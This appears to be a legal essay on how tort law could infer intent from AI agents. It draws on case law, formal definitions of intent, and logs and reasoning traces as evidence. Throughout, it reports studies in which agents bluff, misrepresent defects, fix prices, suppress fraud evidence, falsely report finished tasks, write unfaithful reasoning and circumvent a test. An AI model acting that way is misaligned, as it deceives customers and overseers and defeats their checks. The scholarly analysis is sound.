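### Quoine v B2C2

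*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), from the Singapore Court of Appeal, is the leading common-law decision on whose knowledge counts when software acts. It is a contract case, so it applies to tort only by analogy.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. Its own program placed about 98 per cent of the market-making trades, which ensure that there is always somebody to trade with. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update that program, which stopped placing new orders to trade ether and bitcoin for each other. Over the next six days the existing orders ran down. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

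The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed the software, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders. That was 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

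Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. Four of the five judges rejected this argument because they thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. They then considered what B2C2 would have known if there had been a relevant mistake.

No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. But the software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and it could only do what Boonen had programmed it to do. The majority therefore looked at Boonen's state of mind. They asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake.

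On the evidence, he was not. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he thought a trade at that price was unlikely.

The majority would also have counted knowledge gained after Boonen wrote the code, if he or anyone else running the software had learned of the problem before the trades and left the program on to profit from it. Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" only the next morning, after the trades were complete.

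Lord Mance, the fifth judge, thought the email showed why Quoine should win. Boonen had recognised the error as soon as he saw the trades, and any reasonable trader would have done the same. Lord Mance thought the majority's approach required a programmer to know in advance that every trade at the fallback price would result from a mistake. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He would have let Quoine undo the trades because no outsider had acquired an interest in the bitcoin and B2C2 would lose only a windfall.

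The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade without a final human check, so a court should not imagine one for them. Lord Mance is more persuasive on fairness between these parties. His test works well for undoing a transaction, but it would be dangerous as a test of intent in tort, because most accidents would have been obvious to someone watching with full knowledge of the facts. If a court asked what such a person would have known, Brian Dailey would have been liable even if he had never noticed Ruth Garratt.

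### When nobody wrote the rule

The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own". SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020), an article for technology lawyers, explains why the programmer test may not suit systems that learn from examples. A court could ask Boonen why he typed the figure 10 into his program, but nobody typed "lie to investors" into the Law Commission's hypothetical system, which learned to lie because lies produced more signatures. Several teams may have built the system and its users may have changed its behaviour, so there may be no single person to question. Experts may also be unable to say why it produced a particular message.

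The majority's method depends on someone having chosen the rule that the software followed. People who train a model choose the data, the measure of success and the tests, but the rule that emerges may be one they would have rejected. Making the model deterministic does not really solve this problem, because a language model set up to give the same answer whenever it receives the same input may still give an answer that surprises everyone who built it.

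Some of the majority's reasoning still helps, because they required a programmer to foresee only the type of mistake, not the precise mistake. On that reasoning, a developer that trained a sales model to exploit confused customers could not defend itself by saying it had never heard of the customer who sued.

The majority's rule on later knowledge is even more useful. Suppose a compliance officer at the investment company reads a complaint, checks it, finds that the system has been making false statements to investors, and leaves it running because sales are good. A human at the company then knows the statements are false and wants investors to rely on them. The majority also treated wilful blindness as actual knowledge, so the officer would still count as knowing if she guessed what the complaint said and refused to open it. But if nobody suspected anything, failing to check is at most negligence.

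Under this approach, what a company learns after deployment matters more than what its programmers thought beforehand. The approach also gives the company an incentive to learn as little as possible, and the rule on wilful blindness removes that incentive only once someone becomes suspicious. SCL points out that an advantage of Lord Mance's approach is that a court can apply it by looking at outside events, without finding out how the model reached its decision.

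### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would judge the people behind an AI system by objective standards instead of looking for intent inside the system. They start from the premise that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so if liability depends on intent, a firm might avoid liability by using software to do what an employee would have done. Gervais and Nay call this view of AI "metaphysical denial" because they think legal intent has never depended on inner mental states. The practical disagreement is narrower than it sounds, since Ayres and Balkin are willing to treat programs as if they had intentions where the law requires intent.

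Ayres and Balkin's second premise is that the responsible parties are always the people and companies that design, supply and use the software. They compare these parties to principals acting through agents, and say that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. Few lawyers would object to that principle, but it does not determine how to divide responsibility between a developer and its customer.

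The third premise is that the law already has two ways of handling cases where an actor's state of mind cannot be known or the actor has no mind. It can ascribe an intention, or it can measure conduct against an external standard such as reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin would use both. They would presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They would also require those who design, maintain and deploy programs to act reasonably, even where a human actor would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely.

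The presumption about foreseeable consequences goes well beyond existing tort law. Ayres and Balkin support ascribed intention with the Restatement rule that a person intends a result they know is substantially certain, but that rule requires actual knowledge. Under *Garratt* and *Spivey*, a merely foreseeable result is a matter for negligence, so the presumption would turn much ordinary carelessness into intentional wrongdoing. A court would do better to use Ayres and Balkin's other method, the standard of reasonable care.

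Their last premise is that the reasons for requiring a guilty mind do not apply to software. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court similarly required proof of a speaker's state of mind before a state could punish online threats. These rules protect people who might otherwise stay silent for fear of making a mistake, but a program has no political liberty and cannot be afraid to speak.

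The company behind the program can fear liability, though. A developer liable for every careless error about a senator might make its model refuse to discuss senators at all, and the public would lose accurate answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not protect a malicious libel just because readers might want to hear it. That addresses knowing lies, but not the worry about honest errors, which is the reason for the actual-malice rule.

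A more general objection is that objective standards fail to distinguish deliberate from accidental harm. Two companies' chatbots might publish the same false story about a rival, one because the company ordered it and the other because a filter failed. A court that asks only whether each company acted reasonably would find that both acted unreasonably, and would overlook the reasons for imposing higher damages on the first company and allowing it weaker defences.

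Ayres and Balkin avoid the worst of this because they keep the ordinary rules for humans who prompt a model and publish the result. Someone who designs a prompt to produce damaging claims about a public figure, true or not, would still be acting with actual malice. The same ought to hold for a developer that knows its model is producing libel about a particular person and decides to do nothing. A court can use reasonable care to decide who compensates the victim, and reserve the heavier consequences of intent for people who had it.

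That still leaves the investors in the Law Commission's example unprotected. Ayres and Balkin mention a 2023 US Senate bill that would have dropped the intent requirement for AI-related securities violations and made firms liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Under such a rule, a company that tested and monitored its system properly would owe the investors nothing, however many false statements the system made. If a human adviser had knowingly made the same statements to win business for the company, the adviser would have committed fraud, and the company would normally have been vicariously liable even if it had supervised him carefully. Replacing the adviser with software would therefore have reduced the company's liability, which is the result Ayres and Balkin set out to prevent.

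## Tests that infer intent from a system's behaviour

Courts must infer intent even when the defendant is human. The trial judge in the English murder case *R v Moloney* told jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" and had to judge his intent from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) quotes this direction and observes that people can at least look inside an algorithm. But large models are hard to interpret even with that access, so most proposals for finding intent in software rely on its behaviour and design.

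A finding that a system aimed at a result would not by itself make anyone liable, because a court would still need a person whose state of mind counts. Ashton thinks the finding could be useful evidence about that person. A firm would find it harder to deny knowing what its system was aiming at.

### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay see legal intent as a tool rather than a description of anyone's state of mind. They argue that the law uses it to decide which promises are binding, how much blame a wrongdoer deserves, and when conduct is dangerous enough to justify wider liability. Juries usually infer intent from circumstances, and courts convict corporations, which have no minds of their own. Gervais and Nay conclude that a court may treat an AI system's conduct as intentional when that serves the purpose of the rule, and then attribute the conduct to the people behind the system.

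Jury practice and corporate criminal liability give only limited support for inferring intent from a system's behaviour. Juries treat conduct as evidence of what someone actually wanted or knew, and a court that convicts a corporation normally attributes to it the state of mind of people who work there. Neither practice therefore helps to establish intent when everyone at the firm was honest.

Critics may also object that treating a system's conduct as intentional in effect makes the system a legal person. Gervais and Nay reply that a finding of intent under one rule does not carry over to others. The same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law, and a human or a company bears the consequences either way. They compare the law on animals, which holds owners strictly liable for harm done by a dog they know to be dangerous, without attributing intent to the dog. But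 the comparison also suggests that strict liability for autonomous systems would be simpler, since it would not require a finding of intent.

### Experiments on persistence and bluffing

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to find out whether AI agents show the signs of purpose that courts look for in people. In the first, an agent had to build a web server that checked its users' identities. Gervais and Nay sabotaged the work with missing software, blocked file permissions, a network port already in use, and a settings file that became corrupted partway through. They ran 50 trials, varying the order and severity of the failures at random.

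The agent did not switch to a different goal in any trial, even when it gave up. It rarely repeated a failed command but tried other methods, such as changing programming language or writing its own encryption code. It finished most often when all four failures occurred at once, apparently because small repairs could not work then and it had to start again with a new design. In some trials where it gave up, it had written complete code that would not run in the sabotaged environment.

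In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions. The buyer's agent had to keep the cost down, keep the terms flexible and get access to the source code. The seller's agent had to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither received a template or a list of tactics. Every session ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds, and the contracts contained terms that were not in the agents' instructions. The agents also bluffed by inventing budget ceilings and cost constraints.

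The bluffing matters more for tort than the persistence does. An invented budget ceiling is a false statement meant to make the other side rely on it, which is close to what the tort of deceit covers. Gervais and Nay call such misrepresentation "a predictable byproduct" of autonomous optimisation. If they are right, a firm that knows this and still lets a system negotiate unsupervised will struggle to claim that it did not expect the misrepresentation.

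Gervais and Nay acknowledge that their experiments tested a few kinds of behaviour in controlled conditions and did not establish consciousness or moral agency. Finding no change of goal in 50 trials is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, built and ran the experiments and made the first evaluation of the results with little human direction, so the software running the tests was of much the same kind as the software being tested. Nay's company, Norm Ai, sells legal infrastructure for AI agents, which gives him a commercial interest in how the law treats them. An independent team should repeat the work before a court relies on it.

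Persistence helps to identify the goal that a system is pursuing, but a tort claim usually concerns some other consequence. A satnav, for example, calculates a new route to the same destination after every wrong turn, yet nobody would say that it intends to send lorries past a school.

Suppose the agent in the first experiment had freed the network port by shutting down another company's booking program, which then lost a day's reservations. Its persistence would show that it was trying to build a server, but not whether it was also trying to stop the booking program or destroy the reservations. A court has to separate what the system was aiming at from what merely happened along the way, and persistence towards a goal doesn't distinguish the two. Gervais and Nay treat legal intent as a matter of function, so they could answer that they have no need to separate it from optimisation, but the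 court would still have to identify what the system was aiming at.

### Five factors

Gervais and Nay propose that courts weigh five factors: autonomy, goal persistence, induced reliance, opacity and deployment context. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to sell second-hand gas heaters, and its only instruction is to earn as much as possible. One heater has a cracked valve. The agent has read about the crack in the inspection report, but it tells a customer that the heater passed its safety check. She buys the heater, and it burns her a week later.

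Autonomy counts towards intent here because nobody told the agent to lie, and making a false safety claim goes far beyond an instruction to "earn as much as possible". Persistence also counts if the agent kept changing the subject when she asked about the valve. Induced reliance depends on the design. A shop that presents the agent as "your personal heating adviser" has invited her to trust it.

Opacity means that nobody can reconstruct why the system acted as it did. Gervais and Nay include it because a claimant could otherwise lose solely for failing to prove what no one can explain. They suggest that courts might draw an adverse inference against a defendant who controls such a system. Deployment context lowers the threshold in risky fields such as finance and health care, and where users include children or other vulnerable people.

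These are sensible reasons for holding the shop responsible for the sale, but the last two are poor evidence of what the agent intended. A program that picked its replies at random could be as hard to explain. The same sentence from the same system would look more intentional in a hospital than in a hardware shop. Gervais and Nay accept that their factors "do not establish intent metaphysically" and only justify attributing it for a particular legal purpose. Even for that purpose, the factors are imprecise, because they lead to a single finding about the agent's conduct as a whole. The customer's lawyer needs to know whether the agent meant to give the customer a false belief, to burn her, or both.

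### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) uses a system's design as evidence about the people who shaped it. The paper calls its framework a "permeable" legal fiction, meant to let a court look through the system to the humans who built and used it. Corporate personhood, by contrast, can shield the people behind a company.

The framework uses three features of a system as stand-ins for elements of fault. The system's goals stand in for intent, and a court would identify them from evidence such as the reward function, the score that training teaches the system to maximise. Its ability to predict outcomes stands in for foresight, with logged warnings and risk scores as evidence. Its safety architecture stands in for care, and the court would ask whether the developer left out a precaution that was worth its cost.

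The wording of a system's goal can strongly affect what intent can be inferred. Mukherjee and Chang regard a reward for getting round copyright protection as direct evidence of intent to infringe, but a reward for keeping users engaged "at all costs" as evidence only of recklessness or negligence, even if it predictably leads to harmful content. By the same reasoning, the instruction to "earn as much as possible" does little to show whether the heater shop wanted the system to lie.

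Mukherjee and Chang work through the example of CreatorBot, a system that writes reports. A user asks it for a report on market trends in renewable energy. CreatorBot launches several subordinate agents, called ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. A court would draw a graph with a node for each person, company and AI agent, and arrows for the influence of one on another. It would then label each arrow Heavy, Moderate or Light according to how much that influence mattered to fault:

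1. The arrow from the developer to CreatorBot is Heavy on the facts they imagine. The reward function put speed of data collection above legal compliance. Internal tests had found that the system saw infringing copying as the most efficient route to its goal, and its own logs warned of probable infringement before it carried on. The only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites, which was easy to evade, and CreatorBot could launch ScraperBots without telling the user.
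2. The arrow from the user to CreatorBot is Light, because the request was innocent and the user could not see what the ScraperBots were doing. It becomes Heavy if the user instead tells CreatorBot to pose as an "unrestricted archivist" and get past the access controls on a competitor's research portal.
3. The arrow from CreatorBot to the ScraperBots carries no blame of its own, since neither can be liable. It shows that the copying followed from the developer's design and was not a freak event.

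The graph organises evidence well when several firms are blaming one another or when the design itself is the alleged wrong. Mukherjee and Chang apply it to the American litigation over RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. The government alleged that the software used the landlords' confidential data and that landlords had to give reasons for departing from its recommendations. Antitrust law requires an agreement between competitors, and Mukherjee and Chang would look for it in the landlords' decision to hand their pricing to a system built this way.

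However, the graph has a serious weakness as a test of intent. An arrow can be Heavy because the developer wanted the harm, should have foreseen it, or provided inadequate safeguards, and only the first of these is intent. Mukherjee and Chang would also use a system's training data to attribute constructive knowledge (what someone ought to have known) to its developers. Data drawn from much of the internet contains warnings about nearly everything, so nearly every harm could look foreseeable. Constructive knowledge is also enough only for negligence, not intent.

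Mukherjee and Chang include a safe harbour under which a developer is not at fault for behaviour that neither reasonable inquiry nor the system's own predictions would have revealed. They also admit that some new behaviour may not be clearly traceable to a design choice. The framework might then clear the developer without explaining what the system was aiming at.

### Fixing the result

Computer scientists have tried to define precisely when a system aims at a result. Their basic idea is to suppose the result would have happened whatever the system did, and ask whether the system would still have had a reason to prefer its act. If not, it was aiming at the result.

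Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper with Max Kleiman-Weiner, sets this out mathematically. The definition assumes an agent that assigns a value to each possible outcome, estimates how likely each outcome is, and picks the act with the highest expected value. Call the chosen act *a*, the alternative *b* and the result *R*. The test compares two quantities:

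- the expected value of *a*;
- the expected value of *b* if *R* turned out exactly as it would have done under *a*.

If the second is at least as large as the first, the agent chose *a* in order to affect *R*.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) illustrates the idea with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car along with it. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were going to get it anyway. The destruction of the car was a side effect, since he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to burn regardless.

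The same calculation works for the heater shop. Suppose its agent earns 140 by hiding the cracked valve and 100 by disclosing it, because the customer then insists on a discount.

| What is fixed in advance | Agent earns by disclosing | Agent earns by hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 140 |
| The customer believes the heater is safe | 140 | 140 |
| The heater later burns the customer | 100 | 140 |

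If the customer's belief is held fixed, she pays the full price even when the agent discloses the crack, so the agent gains nothing by hiding it. The agent therefore intended to influence her belief. The burn was a side effect, because hiding the crack still earns the agent 40 more when the burn is held fixed. The five factors could not distinguish the intended effect from the side effect.

An agent may have more than one reason for an act. Suppose that writing the disclosure also reduces the agent's payoff by 2, which the figure of 100 already includes. With the belief fixed, disclosure now earns 138 and hiding still earns 2 more, so a test that fixes only the belief would miss the deception. The formal definitions avoid this by looking for the smallest set of results that, when fixed together, removes the agent's reason to act. Here the set contains the false belief and the saved effort,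 so both count as aims.

The test does not prove dishonesty, because an honest seller who thinks a heater is safe also wants the customer to believe so, and would stop praising it if the customer were already convinced. The agent had read the inspection report, which is some evidence that its safety claim was not an honest mistake, but to find deceit the court would still have to ask which human had read the report.

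### Choosing the alternatives and the variables

The answer can depend on which alternative to lying the court considers. If the only alternative is refusing to sell, the false belief no longer looks like an aim, because a customer's belief earns nothing without a sale. The test would identify the payment as the aim instead. A defence expert might well prefer that comparison. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let whoever applies the test choose the alternatives, and suggest that these may include what society regards as the moral choice. For a claim of deceit, a court should insist on including honest disclosure.

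Whether the test finds intent also depends on how finely the model divides events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a version of the trolley problem in which a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. If the model treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, the bystander intended only the collision, but if it treats them as a single event, he intended the death too. The same difficulty arises when a robot shoves a worker aside, because one expert may model the shove and the resulting bruise as separate events and another may not.

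Ward and colleagues correct another fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which also requires an intended outcome to be the best one the agent considers possible. Suppose an app picks videos to keep people watching, and it scores highest when a viewer happens to fall asleep with the app running. Under the earlier definition, the app intends viewing by sleepers, which it cannot influence, but not the ordinary viewing that its choices cause. Ward and colleagues exclude viewing by sleepers by requiring the agent to believe that its act makes a difference to the outcome.

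### Side effects that tort may still call intended

In tort, the customer's burn may count as intended even though the agent was not aiming at it, because substantial certainty that it would happen is enough. Criminal lawyers use the term oblique intent for a side effect that a person knows is virtually certain. The usual example is an owner who blows up his own plane for the insurance money, knowing that the people on board will almost certainly die. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) adds this kind of intent to the formal test.

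In Ashton's example, the owner values the insurance money at 100 and going shopping instead of planting the bomb at 1. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would go shopping and get 101. If the passengers were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb, because 100 is more than 1. The counterfactual test therefore treats the deaths as a side effect, a result no legal system could accept.

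Ashton proposes counting a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability passes a high threshold. This can be the overall probability or the probability assuming that the agent achieves its aim. Under the second version, an owner whose bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off still obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, because although they will probably survive, they will certainly die if the plan works.

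Suppose that, according to the inspection report, 99 out of 100 heaters with this crack burn somebody within a month. A person who knew that and sold the heater anyway would be substantially certain that it would hurt someone in the customer's home, and a court could find that he intended the burn, even if he regretted it. If the figure were 3 out of 100, he would be reckless or negligent. Judges have never fixed the percentage at which certainty becomes substantial, so Ashton's threshold makes a vague legal question precise.

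Ashton's second version probably goes further than tort does. Suppose the customer is an experienced gas fitter who has only a 10 per cent chance of believing the lie, but will almost certainly be burned if she does. Her overall risk is about 10 per cent, which is far from substantial certainty as courts usually describe it, but the agent still intends the burn under Ashton's second version. The rule comes from proposals to reform English criminal law, and a tort court would have to decide whether to adopt it.

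With oblique intent, the court has the practical advantage of not needing to know what the agent values, but it must still know what the agent predicted. Some systems do not make the relevant predictions because, as Ashton notes, a system can learn by trial and error which acts are rewarded without estimating their other effects. The shop's agent may have learned that hiding cracks raises its earnings but have no estimate of the risk of burns. The court would then have to rely on what people at the shop knew.

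### Watching whether the behaviour changes

No one can directly observe what a language model values, so the figures of 100 and 140 would be hard to obtain in a real case. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition that depends only on behaviour. An investigator guarantees the result and checks whether the system still acts in the same way. If it acts differently, it was aiming at that result.

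One example is an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level during training. The agent collected it reliably. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level. Anyone who inferred its aim from its persistence in training would have wrongly concluded that it went there to collect the coin.

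Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model advised him to take the aspirin. The change suggests that the first answer was meant to get him help.

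In another trial, the model had to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple". When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", the model first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and described this in its written reasoning as a necessary step. Such reasoning can help an investigator, although it may not be a faithful account of what produced the answer.

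In one flawed trial, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, this result implies that the model had translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues think it possible that the model had not recognised the instructions until the word "C-4" appeared in English. Another possibility is that it had recognised them, and the added sentence led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. In either case, the investigator changed more than the outcome he meant to hold constant.

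The two definitions by Ward and colleagues agree only under strong assumptions. The system must choose the best act in every altered situation, and must change its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. The investigator's model of cause and effect must also match the system's. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

An investigator could try the method on the heater shop's agent by telling it that the customer is already convinced the heater is safe and will not change her mind. If the agent then mentions the crack, it probably lied before in order to convince her. But mentioning safety might itself make the agent more careful, as mentioning C-4 seems to have done. And if training had taught the agent to say that every heater passed its check, it would repeat the lie even when she was already convinced. The result would then suggest that the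 agent did not aim to change her belief, although its original lie had deceived her.

### The tests compared on the heater sale

The table shows what a court would need to apply each test to the heater sale, and where each test is likely to go wrong. A false positive means the court finds intent where there was none, and a false negative means it misses intent that was there.

| Test | What the court needs to know | Likely false positive | Likely false negative |
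|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Nay's five factors | How the agent behaved, how the shop presented it and where it was used | A persistent, opaque agent that misread the report and made an honest mistake | A simple, transparent script that somebody wrote to deceive |
| Operational Agency | The reward function, risk records and safeguards | A careless developer who never wanted a lie | A developer who wanted lies but set an innocent-looking sales target and kept few records |
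| Fixing the result | The agent's options, what it expected from each and how it valued them | An honest agent that also wanted the customer to believe the heater was safe, if the court forgets to ask about knowledge | A burn that was certain but earned the agent nothing |
| Ashton's oblique intent | How likely the agent thought the burn was | A burn that was unlikely overall but certain if the lie worked | A burn whose probability the agent never estimated |
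| Watching for a change in behaviour | How the agent acts once the result is guaranteed | An agent that grows cautious because of the investigator's wording | An agent that lies out of habit |

The best test for the customer depends on what she has to prove. For deceit, she would use a test that holds her belief constant, because that tort requires an intention that she rely on the false statement. If a court allowed a battery claim over a faulty heater, she would need to show that the burn was substantially certain, and the agent's earnings would be irrelevant.

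She would still have to connect either finding to a person, for example with sales records showing that the manager had noticed the extra 40 on each cracked heater and left the agent running. The tests would then matter much less, because the court could examine a person's state of mind.

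## Logs, reasoning traces and reruns as evidence of intent

The customer who bought the cracked heater can show her burn and perhaps a screenshot of what the shop's AI agent told her. Almost all the other evidence is in computer records that belong to the shop or its suppliers.

The main record is the interaction log, a timestamped list of instructions, permissions, tool calls, approvals and outputs. A tool call is the model's request to use other software, for example to open a file or send a message. Many systems also produce a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do. The table shows what each kind of evidence can prove.

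| Evidence | About authority | About intent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the principal asked for and which limits she set | The purpose of whoever wrote them |
| Permissions | What the system could do, which may be more than it was allowed to do | Little, unless someone widened them after learning of a danger |
| Tool calls | Whether a step stayed within the limits | What information the system had opened before it acted |
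| Approvals | That a person accepted the step, if the request described it properly | What that person knew at the time |
| Reasoning trace | How the system appears to have read its instructions | Which considerations it wrote down, though others may have mattered more |
| The system's later account | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, except as a lead to check |
| The model's internal activity | Nothing about what the principal wanted | Possibly whether the model registered a fact such as the crack |

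Tool calls are usually the most dependable evidence because ordinary software records them as they happen. If the agent opened the inspection report at 10:02 and told the customer at 10:05 that the heater had passed, the shop can hardly argue that the agent never had the information, though the agent may have misread the report. A manager who clicked "yes" when asked to complete the sale approved the sale, but the click is not evidence that he knew about the valve.

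The system's later account is the least reliable evidence of intent. Constellation Research's *Agents of Chaos paper raises agentic AI questions* (2026) reports that some autonomous agents tested by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues in *Agents of Chaos* said they had completed tasks when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Fortune (2026) describes a developer's complaint that an OpenAI model wiped his production database and later admitted that its tests had deleted the data by mistake. People tend to believe an employee's admission because she has something to lose by making it. That reason does not apply to a model, which composes its explanation afterwards from whatever text it has available.

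Internal activity means the numbers that a model computes between receiving text and producing a response. Researchers can sometimes train a second program to detect from those numbers whether the model has registered a particular fact. Yao argues that this science is too immature to be relied on as proof in a tort case. The method also requires access to the model itself, which a shop that rents its agent does not have.

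The system should not be able to edit its own records. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) put 16 recent models in a scenario where evidence of fraud and harm threatened a company's profits, and most chose to suppress the evidence.

### Deception in simulated businesses

In May 2026, New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement published a study of agents that behaved deceptively in simulated businesses without being told to. Nair reports that they misrepresented product defects, invented company policies and coordinated prices (*Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?*, 2026). The study is very probably an experiment by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, in which agents behaved the same way.

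The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes an experiment by Soltes and Jung with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business settings. They gave 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, a simulated vending machine business to run for a year. Each agent started with $500 and a few snacks and drinks, and had to find suppliers, set prices and deal with complaints. Some worked alone, while others competed in groups of four and could email their rivals. The instruction was to maximise profit, and it neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

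Agents denied refunds by calling defects normal product variation, and made up policies to avoid handling returns. Three formed a price-fixing cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. Soltes says the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents acted deliberately to raise profits. He also says the reasoning logs can sometimes resemble *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law requires.

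A court should read more than the log entry for the disputed act, as the refund logs show. Agents paid for their own computing, so thinking cost them money. At first they weighed refund requests carefully, but later they dismissed most of them, often without review. If a customer's claim came late in the year, the trace for that claim would contain no sign that the agent had considered cheating her, but earlier entries would show it deciding that refund requests were not worth the cost of thinking about them.

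Harvard Gazette describes the kinds of misconduct but not how often each model committed them. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), a separate experiment with competing businesses run by AI agents, classified 12.6 per cent of 2,583 emails between agents as misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. Such emails appeared in all 20 runs, although the experiment was not designed to provoke them. They were more common when an agent was short of stock, and a claimant's lawyer would call that shortage a motive. But the agents often repeated false claims they could have checked, and failing to check may only be carelessness.

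Nair concludes from the reasoning traces that the agents "were developing internal intent". This goes further than the evidence allows, because a trace can contain a plan to deceive without showing that the plan produced the act.

### How often traces reveal the real reason

A reasoning trace is faithful if it shows what actually influenced the answer. To test this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace cites the hint.

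The best-known figures are from Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers, so a litigant who obtains only the chat transcript may miss most of them.

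These percentages depend heavily on which judge is used. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three automated judges on the same 10,276 traces, and they rated 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent of them faithful. One model ranked first under one judge and seventh under another. The results differ mainly because some judges accept any mention of the hint, while the strictest looks for signs that the model relied on it.

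The difference between mention and reliance matters in court too. Suppose the heater agent writes "Report notes crack in valve" in its trace and then moves on to the price. This mention helps to show that the agent had processed the report. The line "She'll want a discount if I tell her about the crack, so I'll say it passed" would show reliance, which is much closer to what a claimant must prove for deceit.

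An incomplete trace can mislead in either direction. If the agent leaves out the discount, a lie for profit may look like a misreading. An honest mistake may look like a lie if the agent leaves out that it took an old repair note to mean someone had fixed the crack. A damning sentence in the trace may also have had no effect on what the agent did. Raconteur reports tests in which agents received office tasks that they could not complete without breaking EU law. Many noted ethical concerns, but most went ahead anyway. If a human employee wrote down such a concern and then carried on, the note would be excellent evidence of knowledge for the claimant, but a model may write the same sentence because its training rewarded expressions of concern.

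Training can also remove evidence of intent from a reasoning trace. Young's *Lie to Me* describes Chen and colleagues' finding that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. A sales agent rewarded for revenue might similarly learn to tell a profitable lie without writing down a reason for it. A court should therefore treat an incriminating trace as useful evidence to check against the tool calls, and give little weight to one that looks innocent.

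### Rerunning the decision

Software can be reset and made to repeat the same decision many times, which is impossible with a human agent such as a shop assistant. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers reset pricing agents to an earlier point, made a change, and compared the price the agents then chose with the original.

Changing one fact can greatly change how an agent behaves. Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026) reports on experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, in which coding agents faced a defective automated test and were told not to circumvent it. Among agents that saw a colleague's accepted shortcut, 94 per cent broke the rule, compared with 4 per cent of those whose shared records contained only legitimate work.

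Suppose an expert restores the heater agent to the moment when the customer asks about the valve and runs it 100 times, and it makes the false safety claim in 40 runs. She then adds a warning to its instructions that false safety claims can injure people, and it makes the claim in only 2 of another 100 runs. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The true rate is probably between 30 and 50 per cent without the warning and below about 7 per cent with it.

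The result shows that the agent had a strong disposition to make the claim in those circumstances, and that a warning would have mostly removed it. It would also help the customer to prove that the shop's failure to give a warning caused her injury. If only 2 runs in 100 go wrong with the warning, at most 2 of the original 40 would have gone wrong anyway. Taking the rates as exact, the chance that a warning would have prevented the false claim is therefore at least 38 in 40, or 95 per cent.

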